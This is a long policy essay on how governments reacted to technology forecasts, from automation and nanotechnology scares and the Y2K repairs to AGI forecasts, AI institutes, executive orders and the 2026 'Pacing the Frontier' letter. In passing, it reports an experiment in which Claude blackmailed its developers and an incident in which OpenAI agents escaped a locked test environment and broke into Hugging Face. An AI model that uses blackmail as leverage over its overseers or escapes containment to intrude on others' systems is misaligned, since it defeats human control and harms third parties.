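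Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He thought self-copying technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because a small group might be able to build them without rare materials or large factories. He called for relinquishment, meaning that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

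No government took that advice. President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative three months before the essay appeared, and spending on it grew every year. In December 2003 President Bush signed a nanotechnology act that authorized about $3.7 billion over four years.

The act partly reflects the more speculative fears. It required officials to consider the ethical and environmental effects of nanotechnology, along with its possible use in building artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a study of whether the country needed rules for self-copying machines. Ray Kurzweil, who had popularized the idea of the singularity, was among the witnesses at a House hearing on the bill. The forecasts of catastrophe thus led to some studies, but the law's main purpose was to develop nanotechnology faster.

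Toxicologists had a more immediate concern about the very small particles that manufacturers were already putting into sunscreens and other products. A substance that is harmless in large grains can behave differently in tiny ones, which have more surface area for their size, and some of which can travel deep into the lungs. Air pollution researchers knew this before anyone worried about escaped machines.

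Critics had reason to think that the talk of grey goo delayed work on these particles. Journalists preferred covering the end of the world to covering lung tests, and a company could dismiss all safety concerns as science fiction. Nordmann's complaint that speculation uses up ethical concern dates from this period.

In Britain, though, the speculation seems to have helped start an inquiry into ordinary risks. By 2003 the press was reporting that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, and the ETC Group, a campaigning organization, wanted a moratorium on new nanomaterials. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their July 2004 report covered self-copying machines only briefly, finding no sign that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and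 that factories and laboratories avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists understood the effects.

The two academies also recommended a research centre on the toxicity of nanoparticles. The government declined to pay for one, and in 2007 its scientific advisers criticized it for doing too little of this research. In the United States, agencies reported spending about $35 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2005, roughly 3% of the federal nanotechnology budget.

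On this evidence, speculation about grey goo probably brought forward the British inquiry but had little to do with the low spending that followed. Officials knew about the ordinary risk by 2004, and the academies had told them to ignore grey goo. They still did not fund the centre, because promoting a new industry was a higher priority.

The neglected research on the health risks of nanomaterials was important. In 2008 researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found inflammation and scarring similar to the effects of asbestos. The experiment could not show whether workers would inhale enough nanotubes to become ill, but a government would want such a study before factories made nanotubes by the tonne. In 2009 the European Union adopted rules that require cosmetics makers to label nanomaterial ingredients.

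### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem had an exact date. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. On 1 January 2000, a computer might treat 00 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would then get minus 60, and a benefits office might stop paying her.

Programmers knew how to fix software that stored years as two digits. They could switch to four digits, or add a rule that treated low numbers, such as 00 to 29, as years after 2000. The work was tedious because somebody had to find every date in millions of lines of old code and check that the repaired system could still exchange data with others. A few specialists had warned of the problem for decades, and "Doomsday 2000", a 1993 article by the consultant Peter de Jager, did much to make managers notice it.

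The White House appointed a coordinator for the Year 2000 computer problem in February 1998. That October, Congress gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about their readiness, since many had kept quiet for fear of lawsuits. The Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ran to several hundred billion dollars. These totals are rough, partly because many companies used the deadline as a reason to replace computers they would soon have replaced anyway.

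Very little went wrong on the day. The most serious American failure interrupted the processing of images from spy satellites for several days, and officials traced it to a faulty repair. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, so they received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster, because Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less or started much later and had few problems. If the danger had been as great as many people claimed, these countries should have had many more.

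Defenders of the spending reply that these countries depended less on old, interconnected computer systems. The countries could also use repairs that others had paid for. When Microsoft or IBM corrected a product for American customers, an Italian bank received the same correction. An organisation that started late could learn from others which equipment needed no attention.

This reply is less convincing for small businesses and schools in rich countries. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that many of them had done little, used the same kinds of computers as everyone else, and had few serious failures. He thought organisations should have left many systems alone and fixed those that broke. That would have been reasonable for a school timetable but reckless for a bank, where one wrong date can spread through millions of accounts before anybody notices.

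Judging each part of the spending separately resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first $30 billion repaired systems whose failure would have cost $200 billion, and the next $70 billion repaired systems whose failure would have cost $20 billion. The country would have gained $120 billion overall but lost $50 billion on the second set of repairs. People who call the effort a success and people who call it an expensive panic could each be right about part of it.

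Engineers could also test what would happen without repairs by setting a computer's clock forward, whereas no similar test was possible for automation or grey goo. When Chrysler tried this at one of its car plants, the security system shut down and would not let people leave. Such tests showed that the fault was real, but not how much harm it would have caused across a whole economy.

### What made governments act?

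The table compares the cases by whether the forecast had a clear date, whether experts agreed on how the trouble would arise, and whether a remedy existed. Nanotechnology has two rows because the fears about it were so different.

| Forecast | Date | Agreement on the mechanism | Remedy available | Main government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment from automation | None | Low; many economists blamed weak demand | Retraining, with uncertain results | Training programme and a commission |
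| Machine intelligence in the 1980s | About ten years | Low | None for the social effects | Research race |
| Grey goo | None | Low | Giving up research | Studies |
| Toxic nanoparticles | None, but products were on sale | Moderate | Testing and chemical regulation | Slow research, later some rules |
| Year 2000 failures | Exact | High on the fault, low on the damage | Known repairs | Repairs on a very large scale |

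Only the year 2000 problem had a clear mechanism, a known remedy and a deadline, and it received by far the largest protective effort. There are too few cases to tell which of these advantages mattered most. The response to nanoparticles suggests that the deadline was important, because regulators had a plausible mechanism and some idea of the remedy but no deadline, and they moved slowly. Money may explain the difference just as well, since a company that ignored the date problem risked its own business, while one that ignored nanoparticles mostly risked other people's health.

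The remedy also had to suit somebody with influence. Vocational teachers wanted training money, DARPA wanted a large computing programme, nanotechnology researchers wanted laboratories, and computer departments had wanted to replace their old systems for years. A guaranteed income and relinquishment would have required governments to take on powerful opponents, and neither became policy. A forecast of upheaval seems to have helped most when people already had a proposal and needed a reason to advance it.

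Forecasts of AI's effects lack most of what helped with preparations for the Y2K bug in 1999. They have no agreed date, and nobody can test which institutions will fail the way engineers tested computers by setting their clocks forward. The debate over automation is a closer match, and the sensible measures in that case were the ones that would have helped people whichever forecast proved right.

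These four cases are a biased sample, however. People remember them because the forecasts were dramatic or the programmes expensive, and in each case the upheaval did not happen when predicted. Anyone who reasons from famous technology scares will therefore conclude that scares are usually exaggerated. Forecasts that came true are often left out because people remember the disaster or reform that followed instead. In 1974, for example, two chemists correctly warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987. Forecasts that nobody acted on and that came to nothing are even less likely to be remembered.

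A fairer method starts from a list written before the outcomes were known. Howard Bowen, who chaired Johnson's commission, included one in his introduction to the 1966 report. He named the public's main fears about technology as nuclear annihilation, environmental damage, harm to people's personalities from urban and industrial life, and unemployment. Those who feared pollution were largely right, and Congress passed much stronger air and water laws within a few years. Fears of mass unemployment were wrong about the following decade. Nuclear war has not happened, but we can't know how much the warnings helped prevent it. Harm to personality was too vague to check. Four fears are too few to estimate how often such forecasts are right, but researchers could build a much longer list from old congressional hearings and follow every forecast in it, including forgotten ones.

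## What have governments done in response to AI forecasts since 2023?

Since 2023, governments have responded to forecasts of advanced AI mostly by setting up bodies to study it and making voluntary agreements with the companies that build it. They have passed fewer binding rules. President Trump revoked the most ambitious American attempt at such rules, an executive order, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it.

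It is hard to tell how much the forecasts contributed. Officials can cite a forecast to promote something they already wanted, as DARPA's managers did with Japan's computer project, or act on one without mentioning it. Timing rules out some explanations, since a forecast cannot have caused a measure that came before it.

### The warnings of 2023

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and company heads signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date or probability, so it was a warning rather than a forecast. But a minister could reasonably infer from the signatures that many well-informed people thought the danger too likely to ignore.

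Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the statement "very carefully". About a week later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He quoted the statement in a speech that October, but told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk. The statement very probably influenced the summit, though Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in regulating AI.

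The AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at the summit in November, grew out of a taskforce on large AI models. The government had promised £100 million for the taskforce in April, five weeks before the statement, partly to build up British expertise in a technology that ChatGPT had just made famous. In June Sunak put it under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". The warnings therefore seem to have changed the purpose of the money more than they influenced the decision to spend it.

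At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories included the United States and China, but none committed to any binding rules.

President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* two days before the summit. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computation, so officials wrote this rule for systems they expected later.

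The White House had already set out its position on several of the order's other subjects, including bias and privacy, in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Extinction warnings can't explain those parts of the order. They may not fully explain the reporting rule either, because officials were also worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried after seeing fake AI images of himself and watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain.

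Some British legislators thought ministers had become too focused on catastrophic risks from AI. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*, which called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer risks, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and images of child abuse. The committee based these views on witnesses' opinions and did not count the staff or money that ministers had moved from one risk to another.

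The committee also relied on its own forecast that existential risks were almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It still asked the AI Safety Institute to work out how a catastrophe might happen and which signs would warn of it. In effect, though, it wanted the government to spend most of its effort on nearer risks.

In February 2025 a new British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Extinction warnings are unlikely to have caused this change, though it resembles the distraction that critics feared, because ministers justified it by national security and economic growth and removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

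### From "around 2050" to "next year"

The most direct use of an AI timeline by a senior politician came on 20 May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke at a conference on the European Union's budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She had also quoted the Statement on AI Risk in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023.

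She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and she said it allocates 90% of the money at the start and can move less than 4% freely. AI was one of her examples, along with the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine, floods and an earthquake.

If AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, the new budget, which begins in 2028, would come too late to prepare for it. Von der Leyen's argument depends more on how far the forecast had moved than on the new date. Even if the new date is also wrong, a forecast that shifts by more than twenty years within one budget period is a good reason not to fix seven years of spending in advance.

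Two months later the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028–2034, which von der Leyen called "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. Euronews' *Von der Leyen launches hugely increased €2 trillion EU budget* (2025) attributed the flexibility to the need to cope with unforeseen crises. The Commission would almost certainly have asked for flexibility without the AI forecast, because it had spent five years improvising funding for emergencies, though the timing is consistent with the forecast having had some effect.

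On 10 November 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter from scientists asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. Seventy-three had signed by then, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The National (2025) reported that the council had learned, from documents the Commission disclosed, that she had relied on remarks by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories considered such remarks marketing.

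A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson added that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". That is a sensible way to plan, but von der Leyen had given the conference a single date with no range, and had attributed the expectation to "we" without naming anyone who held it.

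A week after the letter appeared, when it had more than 200 signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that claims like hers were already shaping policy. They pointed to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also criticised a strategy that calls for organisations to consider AI as a possible solution in every strategic decision, and a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. They noted that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

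The AI Continent plan is their best evidence because it is an official Commission document about investment that mentions AGI. Their other examples are weaker. The Commission expects its own generative AI tool to cost about €7 million over three years, but a chatbot that summarizes documents is useful whether or not AGI is coming. Between 2020 and 2024, before von der Leyen's speech, the Commission paid for the cloud contracts they cite, worth nearly €200 million. European governments also want data centres so that they depend less on American companies.

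In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the postponement later became law. If the Commission had been planning around the forecast of human-like AI in 2026, it should have hurried to protect people from such AI. The forecast may have encouraged the Commission to invest in AI, but it evidently did not persuade officials that the protective rules were urgent.

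### Who read *AI 2027*?

US Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. He mentioned it in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), released on 21 May. Six days earlier, Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo for his *New York Times* podcast, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

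Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Some readers concluded that the scenario had failed, because Vance had focused on the race with China, which it describes at length. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president had not dismissed the idea of a pause.

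The interview is weak evidence for either view, because we don't know what Vance would have said in March, before *AI 2027* was published. He had opposed strict regulation of AI at the Paris summit in February, when Fortune (2025) described him as a vocal critic of Europe's technology rules. American officials had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. *AI 2027* may have given Vance a clearer picture of how people could lose control of AI, but his concern about China did not come from it.

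Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that AGI is near, makes a much stronger claim in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. After Kokotajlo moved his expected date back, Marcus argued that the United States had built its entire national policy on an unsound idea. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was annoyed by the change of date. Krishnan's annoyance suggests that people in the White House had paid attention to the scenario, but the timing counts against Marcus's larger claim. Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, more than two months before the scenario appeared. When he presented his AI Action Plan in July, speakers discussed an arms race with China (Fortune, 2025), which was already a well-established theme. Marcus could still be right that a looser expectation of AGI influenced the administration,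 since company heads had promoted that expectation for years.

Congress also paid attention to the forecasts. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 House committee hearing on competition with China. One member called superintelligence among the largest existential threats, another announced a bill on AGI safety, and a third told colleagues that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of them. Members also asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had blackmailed its developers, so forecasts were not their only source of alarm. In the same weeks, other legislators were trying to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate rejected that proposal 99 to 1 in July, and senators of both parties wanted to protect state laws on matters such as children's safety and artists' rights.

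### A Pentagon committee on AGI

The annual defence act contains the clearest American response to forecasts of AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to create a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse, over several time horizons, the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, study whether rivals are pursuing AGI, plan defences, and consider how people could override AI in military operations. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

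A senator introduced a separate bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" on 31 July 2025 (Senate Bill 2604, 2025), and the timing is consistent with a reaction to that spring's forecasts. But the Pentagon routinely plans for rivals' technology, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a lobby group for AI regulation, counts section 1535 among its policy wins. Vocational teachers played a similar part in the retraining act of the 1960s.

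Congress gave the committee no budget of its own and no power over AI companies. It also left AGI undefined, as Lawfare points out, so two officers could agree on a date for AGI while expecting very different systems. The section, and the committee with it, expires on 31 December 2027, more than two decades before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI, in 2050.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. As it did with nanotechnology in 2003, Congress ordered a study of AI's most dramatic possibilities in a law that mainly promoted the technology.

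A few states went further than Congress. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The year before, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. They told him that evidence for policy should include predictions and analysis as well as harm that had already happened. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a law on AI audits. California's law is probably the best example of forecasts contributing to a binding rule, although legislators could also cite tests of existing models.

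### Forecasts and incidents in 2026

On 2 June 2026, seventeen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Biden had required companies to report to the government, whereas Trump only invited them to submit their most advanced models for review before release. PPC Land (2026) therefore exaggerated when it called the reversal a full circle.

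The existing capabilities of AI systems probably mattered more here than any forecast. Much of the order concerns protecting computer systems (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). By then, Anthropic had restricted Mythos, its most powerful model, to trusted partners such as technology companies and banks (Fortune, 2026). Officials could worry about software that could find weaknesses in a bank's computers without having a view on when superintelligence would arrive.

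On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face that month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask for a slowdown now, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

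The letter's signatories based their argument on a forecast. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not mention the attack. Their request probably predates the news of it, since the organizers must have needed some time to collect so many signatures, and Anthropic, which endorsed the letter, noted that its own research in June had pointed to the same need. But the news made people pay more attention to the request.

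Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* collects comments from the signatories, which mention both reasons. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI cited experts who thought an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. A colleague wrote that recent events had shown the need to put more resources into making AI behave as intended. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. One OpenAI researcher thought humanity had to slow down to survive, while another signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. They could both sign because the letter was only a call for preparation. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a broader appeal, in October 2025, for a ban on developing superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, but it did not lead to a ban.

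Only a small share of AI company staff seem to have signed the letter. One count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on LinkedIn figures for company size, put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, whose names probably mattered more in Washington than the share of staff who signed.

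Politicians cited the behaviour of AI systems more readily than predicted dates. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called recent model behaviour a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They asked AI companies to coordinate the pace of development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. California's and New York's laws passed before the summer's incidents, so they can't have been a reaction to them. The incidents seem to have confirmed a concern these legislators already had.

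In mid-September, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, the administration announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and Trump vowed at the same time never to "stifle" AI.

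The word "superintelligence" had moved from forecasts into the titles Washington gave to government agreements, though Beijing called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Incidents shaped the contents of the agreements more than forecasts did. A hotline and an auditor are both ways of dealing with systems that misbehave now, and the accord, as reported, contains none of the tools for slowing development that the employees had requested. Earlier diplomacy also helps explain the dialogue, since American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

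The order of events suggests that the Trump administration responded more to incidents and demonstrated abilities than to forecasts. In 2025, although the vice president had read *AI 2027*, the administration produced an action plan about winning the AI race. In 2026, when powerful models were restricted and an attack was in the news, it agreed to reviews, audits and talks. But by September, forecasters had also moved their predicted dates earlier, the heads of AI companies were asking for restraint, and an election was approaching with most voters thinking AI was developing too fast.

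Forecasts may also have affected how officials understood the incidents. An official who had never heard of AI escaping human control might have treated the break-in as an ordinary security failure. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether legislators who attended hearings on superintelligence in 2025 were more likely than similar colleagues who did not attend to propose new rules after July 2026.

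### Which measures would be useful anyway?

Governments can justify many of these measures without knowing when AGI will arrive. The table shows how useful each would be if AI advanced much more slowly than forecasters with short timelines expect.

| Measure | Value if AI advances slowly |
|---|---|
| Institutes that test AI models | High, because they can find security flaws in products people already use |
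| Reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order | Low, because few or no models would cross the threshold, but the cost would be low too |
| A more flexible EU budget | High, because floods and wars also need quick spending |
| Pentagon committee on AGI | Low, but it uses little except officials' time |
| Safety reports and outside audits | Moderate to high, if the auditors are independent and companies act on what they find |
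| US–China channel for AI incidents | Moderate, because current agents can already attack foreign companies by mistake |
| Tripling EU data centre capacity | Uncertain, because ordinary demand might not fill the buildings |
| Tools for slowing AI development | Low, unless current systems turn out to be dangerous enough to need them |

The case for tools to slow AI development depends most on the forecasts. To slow down together, the United States and China would need a way to check each other's data centres, and they would have to agree on what to count and whom to let in. That could take years, so the signatories have a good argument for starting before anyone knows whether the tools will be needed. Building the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them, which is the harder decision because a slowdown would delay medicines and other benefits along with the dangers.

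The data centres are the one large expense on the list, and they don't protect anybody from AI. In Europe, at least, officials mentioned AGI in a plan for building more AI while they postponed rules for controlling it. A government that believed its own forecast would have had reason to move quickly on both building AI and regulating it.

Governments may not adopt a measure until a forecast prompts them to, even if the measure would be useful whether or not the forecast came true. They could have paid for independent tests of AI systems in 2019, when companies were already selling software that judged job applicants and recognized faces. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute only after ChatGPT had made AI famous and hundreds of experts had warned that it could cause human extinction.

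## Do forecasts of superintelligence serve the firms that make them?

Forecasts of superintelligence help AI companies raise money, but it is much harder to show that these forecasts have led governments to choose speed over rules, because rivalry with China, lobbying and a general dislike of regulation also push officials that way.

### From fundraising to policy

The critics' argument starts with the companies' need for capital. Companies such as OpenAI have spent more on models and data centres than they have earned, so they need investors who are willing to wait for a return. A forecast that AGI is near gives those investors a reason to invest now. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 to pursue AGI, and calls this the largest funding round by any private technology startup.

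In the second step, the forecast makes the technology look inevitable and decisive. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argued in 2025 that talk of AGI leads people to think another company will build it if one doesn't, so they see little point in refusing. If AGI will also cure diseases and solve climate change, almost any sacrifice made to reach it looks small.

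Governments then favour investment and speed over rules. The AI Now Institute thinks the forecast gives officials an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does. It calls the US government under Biden and Trump the industry's "chief enabler", saying both administrations used public investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to keep American companies ahead.

The first step has the best support, because the companies make these claims openly. The vagueness of the term "AGI" also helps them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports, its contract with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The contract needed a definition because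 Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once AGI arrived. An investor and a minister who both hear that AGI is two years away may therefore understand the term quite differently.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "goal lottery", in which money or luck leads researchers to adopt a goal that lacks scientific or social merit. They cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem, but they doubt it, because "intelligence" and "generality" sound so beneficial that interested parties could still use the words to promise utopia or warn of catastrophe when asking for power and resources. But their evidence is about how researchers choose goals, so it does not show how governments choose policies.

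The claim that forecasts lead to weak regulation has the least support. California's law on catastrophic risks and Biden's reporting rule suggest that forecasts can lead to rules as well as subsidies.

Some critics reply that rules can serve the companies too. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting describes the companies' message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in 2023 to license powerful models, many people suspected that he wanted a licence that small competitors could not afford. This is a reasonable suspicion about a particular proposal. But if critics count both strict rules and the absence of rules as evidence that forecasts serve the industry, no policy could count against that claim. Critics need to say beforehand which rules a self-interested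 company would want.

Firms in the industry also have conflicting interests. The AI Now Institute says warnings of extinction make AI look all-powerful and have helped to justify stricter export controls. The chip maker Nvidia opposed those controls, which cost it billions of dollars in Chinese sales, while Anthropic supported them.

### How promises become obligations

Sociologists studied how predictions attract money long before AGI became a business plan. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how claims about the future affect people in the present. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) recommend looking at the future instead of into it, by asking how people use predictions to gather resources. They think promises are especially important before a product is on sale, when its makers cannot yet demonstrate its value but must keep investors interested.

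Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements. One of his cases was a research project at the chemical company Akzo that survived partly because people expected so much of it. Another was the worldwide race for high-definition television, in which European governments and companies answered Japan's system with their own analogue standard. They gave it up in 1993 as digital television overtook it.

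The same process could happen with AI. A company announces that AGI is possible by 2030. Investors fund it, and its rivals announce similar plans to avoid appearing to fall behind. Journalists ask the technology minister what the country is doing about AGI. Before long, a government without an AGI strategy looks negligent, although nobody has new evidence about whether AGI is possible by then.

Promises also bind the people who make them. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) quotes a founding article of the field on how expectations attract allies, such as investors and regulators, and create "mutually binding obligations and agendas". A company that has raised billions of dollars for AGI has to keep showing progress towards it, even if some of its researchers would rather work on something else. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues,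 2006) likewise emphasizes that expectations guide people's activities, give them legitimacy and attract investment.

Sociologists use the word "promise" loosely, though, which can be unfair to forecasters. Nerlich describes how a sociologist applied the word to a claim by David Keith, a scientist who studies solar geoengineering, that it would be cheap and technically easy. Keith replied that he was confident nobody could predict exactly what geoengineering would do, and a journalist pointed out that his book also discussed the dangers. A warning about superintelligence can also be called a promise. It may attract investors because it implies that the technology is powerful, even if its author wanted to scare them away.

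Belsunces Gonçalves applies these ideas to AGI and coins the term "deep hype" for promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them. He argues that companies' changing predictions of when AGI will arrive often reflect funding cycles and competition. In September 2024, for instance, Altman spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and a month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

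But he does not compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds, which would be the obvious test. One of his examples also fits the theory badly. In 2011, when almost nobody was investing large sums in AGI, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2028. Legg already had a company to promote, but the recent investment boom cannot explain his forecast.

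### Do people without a stake say anything different?

If people forecast early dates for AGI because they profit from them, those who don't profit should give later dates, and many do. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI around 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In a 2025 survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute cites this result as evidence against the companies' claims, although a respondent who expected a new method soon could have given the same answer.

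Some people with little to gain agree with the companies or give even earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which sells no AI models, forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected to lose his shares as a result. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has spent his career mainly in universities.

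All of these people have some interest at stake. A forecasting group needs donors and readers, and a famous scientist may enjoy being seen as a prophet. The critics have interests too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want research money and computing power spread more evenly across different approaches, which would benefit many academics, and two of them work at Google. Dismissing everyone with an interest would mean dismissing both the forecasters and their critics.

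Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies developing them. The companies would then employ mostly optimists, whose forecasts could be sincere. If optimists are usually wrong, those forecasts would still be too early on average, so outsiders should correct for this bias as well as for deliberate marketing.

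Hinton's and Bengio's independence also does not rebut the critics' argument about the effects of warnings. The AI Now Institute says the people who most fear existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Even a sincere warning could persuade a government that it must have the dangerous technology first.

### The race with China

The argument that countries must race to build superintelligence because it will arrive soon also depends on the belief that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage and be able to control it.

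Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of race rhetoric from those of a real race. The rhetoric can make countries less willing to cooperate and can help start the race it describes, much as a rumour ruined a sound bank in Merton's example. In a real race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety, and the competition could lead to conflict. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that the main danger for each country is that fear of losing will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Chatham House (2023) lists four assumptions that AI policymakers should question, including the belief that AI development is a race between states.

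Whether a country should delay for safety testing can depend on how much more first place is worth than second. Suppose first place is worth 100 and a six-month delay for testing lowers the country's chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points. The delay also lowers the chance of an accident by 10 points, and an accident would do 100 in harm, so the expected benefit is 10. In ordinary competition, where second place is worth perhaps 90, the delay lowers the expected value of the race by only 2, and the country should test. If second place is worth nothing, the delay lowers it by 20, and the country should hurry.

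But superintelligence might also make the accident far worse. If the country would lose 1,000 in an accident, the same tests are worth 100, and it should delay even if the winner of the race takes everything. This assumes that one country's delay makes the world safer, which may be false if its rival carries on and has the accident instead. An agreement to delay together would solve that problem, and neither country would fall behind.

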